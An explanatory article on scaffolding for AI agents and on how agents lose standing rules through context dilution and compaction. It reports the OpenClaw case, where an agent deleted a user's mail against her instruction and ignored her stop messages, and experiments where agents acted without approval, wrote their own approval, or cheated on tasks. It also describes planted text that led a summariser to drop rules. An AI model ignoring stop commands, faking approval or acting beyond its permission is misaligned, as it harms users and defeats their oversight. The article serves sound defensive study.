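# External scaffolding for AI agents: how task documents, retrieval, tests, review and rollback keep agents within their constraints

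## What scaffolding is and where an agent's constraints are kept

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and respond to the results. Scaffolding is everything outside the model that developers add to keep an agent on its task and within its rules. It includes files of standing instructions, progress records, tests, automatic checks, human approval, and saved states to restore when something goes wrong. Developers build it because agents on long tasks often stop following rules they received at the start, even as they continue the task.

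### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In a widely discussed case from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw on her real email inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email and calendars. In a follow-up post that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the same routine had been working on a "toy inbox" for weeks. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, began "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting mail anyway.

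Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them under the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that her post had close to 10 million views.

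The stop messages probably failed because OpenClaw's code did not recognize their wording as a command to halt. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told Yue that the code already treated a plain "stop" as such a command. Other wordings presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation, which it could act on or ignore. Within days OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also halts on "stop openclaw" and on the exact message "do not do that". The release notes do not list "Stop don't do anything". Even in later versions, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, an ordinary message sent during a run either goes to the model or waits until the run ends, depending on a setting.

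According to Yue, the agent began deleting because her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", the step in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. During compaction, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". This is her own account, not the finding of an investigation, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, attributes it to her in *Incident 1542* (2026).

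Two details don't fit Yue's explanation well. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is weak evidence, since her question had just brought the instruction up again, and a model can produce a confession from the question alone. The second detail is harder to dismiss. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. She thought she might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". Her explanation is still plausible, and Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, has since produced the same kind of failure in controlled experiments.

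### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, so a program called the harness has to give it everything it needs each time. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the system that determines when the model runs, "what it reads and what it may do".

One step of the loop for an email agent like Yue's runs roughly as follows, in the order given in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The user sends a message. The harness assembles the model's input: a system prompt with the operator's fixed instructions, followed by descriptions of the available tools, any files of standing rules, and the conversation so far. The model reads this input and generates text that is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular tool with given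 inputs. A typical call searches the inbox and returns up to 20 messages. The harness checks whether its settings allow the call, runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and saves the record. Then it calls the model again with the longer input.

The model can only write a request to act on the mailbox, which the harness then carries out or blocks. Every check outside the model depends on this separation between requesting an action and carrying it out.

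A session is a chain of such steps. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes one in which the user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls.

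Everything in the chain accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading a big file or a crowded inbox can use thousands of tokens in a single step. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it by having a model summarise the older part and replacing that part with the summary. Recent messages stay unchanged. Anthropic warns users that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process.

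OpenClaw compacts in much the same way and by default doesn't notify the user. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees on its next turn. If Yue's version worked like this and her account is right, her instruction was still in a file on the Mac mini while the agent emptied her inbox.

### Goals and constraints

The goal of a task is the result the user wants, and a constraint is a rule about how the agent may get there. If you ask a friend to buy dinner for six, the dinner is the goal, while "nothing with peanuts" and "bring me the receipt" are constraints. A constraint can be a prohibition, like the peanut rule, or a requirement, like the receipt rule.

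The friend can come home with a good dinner and still have broken both rules. Constraints are easy to lose because the work can go on without them. Yue's agent never lost track of its goal of clearing out old mail.

Prohibitions and requirements also fail in different ways. An agent breaks a prohibition with a single action, which a check can block if it detects the action beforehand. A requirement fails when the agent doesn't do something, so a check has to account for when that thing was due. Some rules can be written in either form. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is a prohibition, while her shorthand for it, "confirm before acting", is a requirement.

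### Three places to keep a constraint

A constraint can be kept in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in its context, or outside the model, in the harness and the systems around it.

| Place | Who can change the rule | How fast | Can the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever trains the model, usually the company that made it | Slowly, through further training | It cannot lose the rule in mid-task, but it may still break it |
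| Context | Users, project teams, administrators, sometimes the agent itself | At once | Yes |
| Outside the model | Whoever controls the harness or the machine | As soon as they edit a setting | No, for actions that the check recognises |

Training suits rules that hold for nearly everyone, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. It cannot teach an agent that one company sends its status reports through a particular channel, or that one user wants the agent to ask first this evening. But rules instilled by training hold up much better through compaction than rules given only in the context. Chen measured the violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule, before and after compaction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules that existed only in the context, and by 6 for safety norms that models tend to uphold unprompted.

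Context is the natural place for rules that apply only locally. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the CLAUDE.md files in which users write standing rules for Claude Code. An IT department can write one for an organisation, a team can share one for a project, and a user can keep one for personal preferences. A change takes effect as soon as the model reads the new text. But Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and offers "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially for vague or conflicting rules.

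A rule's place in the context also affects whether it survives compaction. Claude Code's harness sends the system prompt with every request and re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction, but it does not do the same for a rule that a user typed into the chat. When Chen put the same rule in the system message, which the harness preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. Yue's rule was in the chat. After the incident, her agent wrote it into a memory file, which would have survived compaction, according to Tom's Hardware.

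Permission settings and hooks enforce rules outside the model. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, such as before every tool call. If the hook rejects the call, the harness does not execute it and sends the model a rejection message instead of a result. A hook that held every delete command for Yue's approval would have protected her inbox even if the model could no longer see her instruction.

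Such a check can only block actions that software can recognise. A rule like "be tactful with customers" has no command for a hook to match. Anthropic advises administrators to use settings to block particular tools, commands and file paths, and to leave code style and reminders about data handling to the instruction file. After a rejection, according to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach may be harmless, or it may reach the same forbidden result by a route the check doesn't cover.

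### What it takes for a rule to last

Constraint retention means that a rule given once still governs the agent's later actions. If the rule works through the context, it has to be stored in a lasting record and be in the context when the model chooses an action, and the model has to follow it.

Yue's case has two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. By her account, the record survived but the rule had dropped out of the model's context, so putting it back would probably have helped. If the agent's "Yes, I remember" was accurate, the model broke a rule that was in its context, and another copy might not have changed anything.

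Nijkamp and colleagues, at Salesforce, ran into both problems when they had an agent work for ten days on reproducing a published machine-learning result. They stored information on the principle that "Nothing may live only in a context". The main agent started from an empty or newly summarised context 47 times, and each time it resumed work from files, which the harness had it re-read at the start of every session and after every compaction.

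That did not ensure that rules were followed. Some of the agent's helper sessions watched long computations, and a helper that finished too early left expensive hardware idle. After this first happened, a rule against finishing early was added to every helper's written brief. After it happened again, the rule was built into the harness as a guard that prevents a session from ending while its computation is still running, and the problem did not recur. This was one campaign and had no comparison run without the guard, but it clearly shows a rule being moved from the context into the harness because stating it in the context was not enough.

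The parts of scaffolding divide up by which of these conditions they serve:

- Instruction files serve storage, and also presence, because the harness loads them into the context.
- Progress files and task lists serve storage, by recording decisions and unfinished work for later sessions.
- Retrieval serves presence, by bringing stored rules back into the context, and its simplest form is pinning, which reinserts them word for word after every compaction.
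- Tests serve obedience, by exposing work that breaks a rule a program can check.
- Gates, the checks that can block an action, serve obedience by enforcing the rule whatever the model decides.
- Human review and approval serve obedience where the decision needs a person's judgement.
- Checkpoints and rollback serve none of the three, and exist to undo what can be undone after a rule has failed.

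## How agents lose constraints during long tasks

An agent can lose a constraint through dilution or deletion. Dilution means that the rule is still in the model's context but affects its actions less, typically because a lot of other text has accumulated around it. Deletion means that compaction has removed the rule from the context. Yue's account of her inbox describes deletion, while her agent's "Yes, I remember" suggests something closer to dilution.

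### Dilution: the rule is present but has less effect

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests 12 models in 4,416 trials of a scripted debugging session. In turn 2 of each session, the model reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three require it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with "[AUDIT-OK]", and include the incident number INC-08453. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After a set number of turns, from 5 to 25, the user asks for a detailed written account of the incident, which models tend to write with bullet points. A program then checks the reply against each rule.

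The trials compared three conditions. The first was the plain session. The second added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the task didn't need. The third added tool descriptions of similar length but blander content, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

In the plain arm, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. The policy file was in its context throughout, and the longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens, far below the model's limit.

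That result covers one rule in one model, and the other results are less consistent. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided the first person in 97% of trials and headers in 87%, though its compliance with the code-block rule had fallen to 53%. Requirements didn't always hold either. Qwen 3.5 ended its replies with "[AUDIT-OK]" in fewer than half of the trials at every depth, while Nemotron 120B followed all three requirements more often as sessions went on. Gemma 4 31B had only 2 violations in 363 trials. Gamage recorded rule-by-rule results for only these four models. Several of the other eight, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, were already old, and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so its rate of full compliance could not fall further.

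Gamage's explanation is that the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates, and that this affects prohibitions more because the model has to override a habit in every reply to follow them. Gamage acknowledges another explanation and could not rule it out. A model that has written INC-08453 in ten earlier replies can copy it from them, but replies without bullet points contain nothing to copy. Once the model uses a bullet point, that becomes an example for the next reply.

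The text around a rule also affects whether a model follows it. At turn 5, Qwen obeyed the bullet-point ban in 60% of plain trials but in only 10% of those with the unneeded cloud tools. Gamage ran the third arm on two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and there the bland text did much less harm than the cloud tools. Gamage estimates that the content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62% of the added failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. Across all trials, failures rose with the number of tokens, but the trials with the most tokens were largely the ones with extra tools, so this trend can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

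Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", but did not test any rule like the second. Models use bullet points by default in long replies, while few disclose hostnames or delete mail unless something in the task calls for it. A ban on those actions therefore has a weaker tendency to override and would probably lose its effect more slowly.

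A model can also break a rule it still remembers. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, opened each conversation with one standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then had the user ask ordinary questions on the same subject for up to 12 turns. Whenever one of the seven models broke the rule, the researchers went back to a copy of the conversation and asked the model to state the rule instead. The models could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%). This is better evidence that a model remembers the rule than the confession of Yue's agent, because the question didn't reveal the rule.

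These results are weaker evidence that rules fade as a conversation goes on, because models succeeded in 90.9% of tests at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 47 of the 79 failures, but models still remembered the rule in 84.4% of the other 32. The scoring also counts an answer as a failure if it follows the rule but doesn't do what the user asked, so some of the 70 failures in which the model remembered the rule may not have broken it.

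Zhu and Yuan then ran longer conversations with the other six models, using only numerical, format and logical rules. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could always state the numerical rules but followed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the answer. A model that can't keep count as it writes will overrun a word limit even if it remembers the limit, so reminding it probably wouldn't help much.

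### Deletion: compaction removes the rule

Compaction loses rules because a summary has to leave out nearly everything. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of 100,000-token conversations were on average 182 times shorter than the originals, or roughly 550 tokens long. The summariser is usually the same model that does the task, and the harness prompts it to write down what the agent will need to continue, which may not include the constraints.

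Chen measured the consequences across seven models and nine rules. Each session opens with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the harness compacts the conversation, and the user then asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. With the full conversation in context, no agent broke a rule. After a single compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they were never given the rule.

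Chen also found that agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary still contained it, but in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These totals include sessions in which Chen had planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. GLM broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary lacked it, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

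In the main test, GLM had no violations after compaction, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a violation rate of 59%. To find out whether GLM was better at following rules or at writing summaries, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the violation rates for five company rules, with 15 sessions for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
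|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three agents did well with GLM's summaries, and GLM did badly with the other models' summaries. A harness can clearly make a well-behaved model look unreliable by giving it a poor summary. But the agent matters too. With the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations track the summariser and not the agent.

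Shorter summaries lost the rule more often. As Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The main test used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may be too high for a harness that allows longer summaries. But a long task usually involves several compactions, and after four the violation rate reached 78%.

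Some harnesses cut old messages instead of summarising them. This was the worst of the four methods Chen compared, with violations in 38% of sessions. A method that always keeps the opening turn had none, because the rule was in that turn. Chen also tested components from existing agent toolkits, using DeepSeek as the agent and running 20 sessions with each component. The violation rate was 65% with a summarising set-up in LangGraph and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops old messages.

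The gap between company rules and safety norms was wider for some individual rules than on average. Compaction raised violations by 67 percentage points for a company rule that emails must be in English, and by 62 points for the company's ban on external email. It did not change violations of the safety norms against disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logging.

An outsider can deliberately make an agent lose its constraints. The summariser reads the whole conversation, including documents and web pages the agent has opened, and any of these can contain instructions aimed at the summariser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored a plain note to leave out the "deprecated" compliance rules. When the planted text was instead an instruction to drop policy notes to stay within the token budget, Claude broke its assigned rule in 65% of sessions.

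### The inbox incident as an experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to review them all and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The delete command required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent messages like "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

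No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 75 sessions the summary had lost the rule, even though OpenClaw's prompt specifies a "Constraints & Preferences" section, where Yue's instruction would belong. Agents deleted mail in 28 of those sessions, and in 2 of the 25 where the rule had survived.

These numbers fit a simple formula. Let r be the share of sessions that kept the rule. Let v_lost be the violation rate among sessions that lost it, and v_kept the rate among sessions that kept it. Then:

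violation rate = (1 − r) · v_lost + r · v_kept

Here r is 25/100 = 0.25, v_lost is 28/75 ≈ 0.373 and v_kept is 2/25 = 0.08. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.373 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30, the 30% that Wang and colleagues observed.

The formula is always true because it only adds up the two groups of sessions. It is useful because its terms have different causes. Deletion lowers r, dilution raises v_kept, and v_lost depends on what the agent does when it has no rule to follow.

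If the summary were perfect (r = 1), the violation rate would equal v_kept, which is 8% here. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by repeating the rule in the user's first message after compaction, and agents still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

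The gap between 8% and 13% probably means little. The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions that kept the rule came from only 5 summaries. The results suggest that about one session in ten goes wrong even when the agent can see the rule. This makes Yue's explanation more credible, though the experiment can't show what happened on her computer.

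### What agents do once the rule is gone

v_lost was 37% in the inbox experiment and 38% in Chen's, but it is very different in other tasks. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated jobs in which the researchers controlled whether the agent's summary contained the rules. In one job, the agent has to restore a failing service. It may prepare a rollback to the previous software version, but needs the release owner's approval before carrying it out. When the summary leaves out the rules but still mentions the goal and the earlier version, the agent rolls back without approval.

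They compared three versions of four such jobs, with 100 runs of each version across five models. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full conversation or a summary that included the rules. When the summary left the rules out, agents broke them in 87% of runs. In these jobs, shortening the conversation did no harm as long as the summary kept the rules.

The researchers removed the rules every time, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often compaction causes violations. In the formula, they set r to 0 and measured v_lost. They also chose jobs with high violation rates. Across all ten jobs in that part of the study, agents without the rules broke them in 62% of runs. The rate ranged from 20% for granting someone privileged access to 100% for returning to earlier software.

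An earlier part of the study used six other jobs and varied the pressure on the agent, for example with an approaching deadline. In runs where the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%. When agents could see all the rules, they still took the forbidden action in 28 of 300 runs. The table lists these results with the others.

| Experiment | Violations when the rule was lost | Violations when the rule was kept |
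|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 37% of 75 | 8% of 25 |
| Chen, nine rules | 38% of 315 | 0% of 90 |
| Ying and colleagues, six jobs | 55% of 300 | 9% of 300 |
| Ying and colleagues, ten jobs | 62% of 250 | 0% of 250 |

In all four experiments, agents rarely broke the rule when it was still present but often broke it when it was missing. The harm from compaction in practice therefore depends mainly on r.

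### How often rules survive compaction

Estimates of r vary widely. Wang and colleagues planted 15 hand-written rules, such as using metric units or not opening files in a confidential folder, in 100,000-token records of chats, tool use and web research. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Two methods that shorten the text without summarizing it kept almost none. In tests on longer records, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in one setting and 6.7% in another.

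The records were somewhat artificial. Each chat record, for example, combined about 128 separate conversations. But survival was also low in the research records, which were single continuous tasks. Stating that a rule was important helped a little. In the tool-use records, putting "This is an important constraint" in front of a rule raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt.

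Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in real software problem reports, such as "just ignore the runtime errors about being unable to send the tracing information". The best method kept 28.6% of these rules, but losing the others had a modest effect. When the researchers offered a model one action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the model chose correctly in 80% to 86% of cases after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the rule was put back. Many of the lost rules probably required something the model would have done anyway.

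Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that instructions survived much better in real use. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. Many of these instructions described features to build, though, and summaries dropped only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

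Nearly two-thirds of the instructions most like constraints still survived, far more than 17%. The real sessions used a different harness and models, and their instructions weren't planted in unrelated text. For a coding agent in ordinary use, losing about a third of such rules at each compaction is probably a better guess than losing five-sixths, but that is still a high rate for a rule that protects something important.

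### Why benchmark scores don't show the loss

Developers could easily miss this, because agents keep doing good work after they lose the rules. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read, and training small language models. They set compaction to start at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Early compaction lowered the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers.

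The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

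Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from, so losses accumulate, though more slowly than they would at a constant rate. If each compaction deleted 31% of the surviving rules, as the first one did, then only 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%, would be left after ten, and the average summary would lack 2.9 rules instead of the observed 1.93. One likely reason is that the average combines summarisers that drop few rules with others that drop many.

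Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. The agent's code and notes are on disk, so it can reread them after compaction and continue, but the rules were only in the conversation. A score that counts passed tests depends on the code, so developers can't use it to check whether the agent still has its rules.

The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, while the anti-cheating rules were still in context, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules made them cheat. Cheating may even cause the loss, if an agent that is already cheating is less likely to write the rules into its summary.

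### Whether length alone does harm

Researchers disagree about whether a long context makes a model perform worse even when the context is missing nothing. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as the input grows, even when there is little or no distracting text and the relevant information is at the beginning and end, where models use it best. There were exceptions, including a set of maths problems on which Gemini improved by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens.

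*ProgramDistill* (2026), a study of nine models on coding tasks, attributes less of the drop in agents' performance to context length. Agents scored lower on tasks that required more interdependent repairs, and those tasks also produced longer contexts. But contexts grew little beyond about four such repairs, while scores kept falling. Scores also fell as the number of interdependent repairs rose among runs with contexts of similar length.

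Both studies measured whether the model got the task right. Whether a model follows rules seems to depend at least as much on other features of the context as on its length. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models recalled facts almost perfectly up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but their ability to follow rules collapsed by the time they had 80 to follow at once. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) found that models obeyed the same instructions 26% of the time when they were in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated them. The content of an instruction made about four times as much difference as its location.

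Agents can also lose a constraint when another instruction conflicts with it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicts between an instruction from the operator, who sets up the agent, and one from another source. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator in 76% to 85% of cases when the instructions stood alone, and in 46% to 70% when realistic text surrounded them. With the surrounding text, the models usually followed the later instruction. That text made the prompts longer, but some of it also mentioned other documents or approvals, so length alone may not explain the drop.

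There is little evidence that length alone makes agents break prohibitions on actions. Chen's GLM agent never broke a visible rule, but its 5,900-token conversation was short by current standards. The inbox experiment is more informative because its agents worked through 100,000 tokens with the rule near the top. None deleted anything until compaction, although this was only 20 runs of one model. Gamage's Mistral, however, broke the bullet-point rule with far less text in its context. The two results are compatible if a growing context mainly weakens bans on things the model does by habit, which include using bullet points but not deleting a user's mail.

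Compaction is more likely to delete a rule from a longer conversation. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use records, up to about 90% of rules survived the compaction of a 10,000-token conversation. With gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt, a rule at the start survived 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. A rule in the last message before compaction survived about 80% of the time at either length, which suggests that survival depends on the distance between the rule and the request for a summary rather than on the conversation's total length. Compacting earlier should therefore save more rules each time, but it also means more compactions over a task, each of which could delete the rule. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they could not say which effect is larger over a whole task.

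## Instruction files: standing rules written for the agent

An instruction file is a text file of standing rules that developers keep with a project's code, so that an agent gets the same rules in every session. It solves part of the problem in Yue's inbox, because compaction can remove a rule from the conversation but not from a file on disk. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, while Claude Code looks first for CLAUDE.md. Over 60,000 open-source projects have such a file, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

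### What the files contain

Here is a short invented file for an online shop:

```
# AGENTS.md

- Before you report that a task is finished, run `pytest tests/unit`.
- Write status messages with `logging`, not `print`.
- Never edit anything in `billing/migrations/`.
```

The first line is a command rule, which specifies what the agent should run and when (pytest is a program that runs a project's tests). The second is a style rule about how new code should look. The third is a prohibition, which here protects the scripts that change the billing database.

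In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The median length was 638 words, and the longest file had over 16,000. Most of the content is practical. Of the 2,303 files surveyed in *Agent READMEs* (2025), 69.9% covered implementation details and 62.3% covered build and run commands, but only 14.5% covered security.

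Much of the text in these files isn't a rule. Voria and colleagues had a language model extract 14,902 statements from 621 versions of such files, and only 58.6% explicitly told the agent to do something concrete. The model classified 44.0% as also describing something an outsider could later check in the code, though a hand-checked sample suggested the share was nearer 28%. An instruction to run the linter, a program that looks for style errors, is clear, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it. The same is true of the shop's rule about running tests.

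Developers usually write these files, although many harnesses have a command that makes the agent draft one after looking through the code.

### How the file reaches the model

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code puts the contents of CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt. A preamble tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also delivers AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the emphatic wording. Either way, the model receives the rules much as if the user had typed them before giving the task.

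Large projects can have several instruction files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins them from the project's top folder down to the folder where the agent is working, so that the most specific rules come last and override earlier ones. Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words, so a long general file can keep a more specific one from being added.

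All of this happens before the agent has done any work. By the end of a long task, the rules may be tens of thousands of tokens back in the context, and the model still has to apply them to each new action. Claude Code re-reads the file after each compaction, which keeps the rules from being deleted, but they can still have less influence on the model as other text accumulates.

### Task success and obedience

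Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether instruction files help agents complete programming tasks. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real problem reports from 11 popular Python projects. They also built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. An agent succeeds at a task if its code passes a set of tests.

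Four agents attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open-weight model. Each agent worked once without a file and once with a file its own model had generated. On the new tasks, each also worked with the developers' file.

Neither kind of file clearly changed the success rate. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2% on the new tasks (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Both kinds raised the cost of running the agents, generated files by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files by about 19%.

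The files didn't help, even though agents acted on them. Agents with a file ran more tests and searched more of the code. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap is probably because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, but agents also used such tools more often with a file than without one. Many of the files included overviews of the code, but these didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

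A success rate doesn't measure whether agents obeyed their rules, either in Salle and colleagues' experiments or in the invented shop. An agent in the shop could edit the forbidden billing folder and still fix the checkout page and pass its tests. Another could follow all three rules and fail because the bug was too hard for it.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, examined why context files don't change agents' success. The July 2026 experiment had 288 scored runs on tasks from three Python projects, with 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Each agent worked without a context file, with the full file in its prompt, or with a set of notes it could look up on demand.

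| Context supplied | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Full instruction file | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Notes to look up | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

The experiment is too small to settle much on its own. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. But Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed, and these suggest a reason for the result. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code refreshed the token only after a request had failed. The agent needed a better design, which a file of project conventions wouldn't have given it.

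One file, which warned that the project's full test suite takes over 20 minutes, did seem to change how Claude Code worked. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the notes. The average attempt took 2,689 seconds without the file and 2,066 with it. These results come from just five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after seeing the data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

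*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, the opposite of the ETH Zurich result. The effect probably depends on what the file says, since a rule to run more tests adds steps and a warning about slow tests saves them.

### Obedience within a session

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, directly measured how often agents followed a rule that none would follow by accident. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to put the comment "// @tracked" at the start of the body of every function (a named block of code that does one job) that it wrote or changed. A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. Agents never wrote the comment without the file, but with it they wrote the comment in just under two-thirds of functions in the main experiment.

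McMillan varied four features of the files that developers often worry about.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
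| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the results are evidence of no effect within the tested range. For position and number of files, they don't rule out an effect of up to about six percentage points. A 500-line file did no worse than a 25-line one in this experiment, although Anthropic advises users that Claude follows concise instructions more consistently.

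Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code. With each further function, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by 5.6% on average. Odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying, so an agent that complies 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ten functions later, the odds would be:

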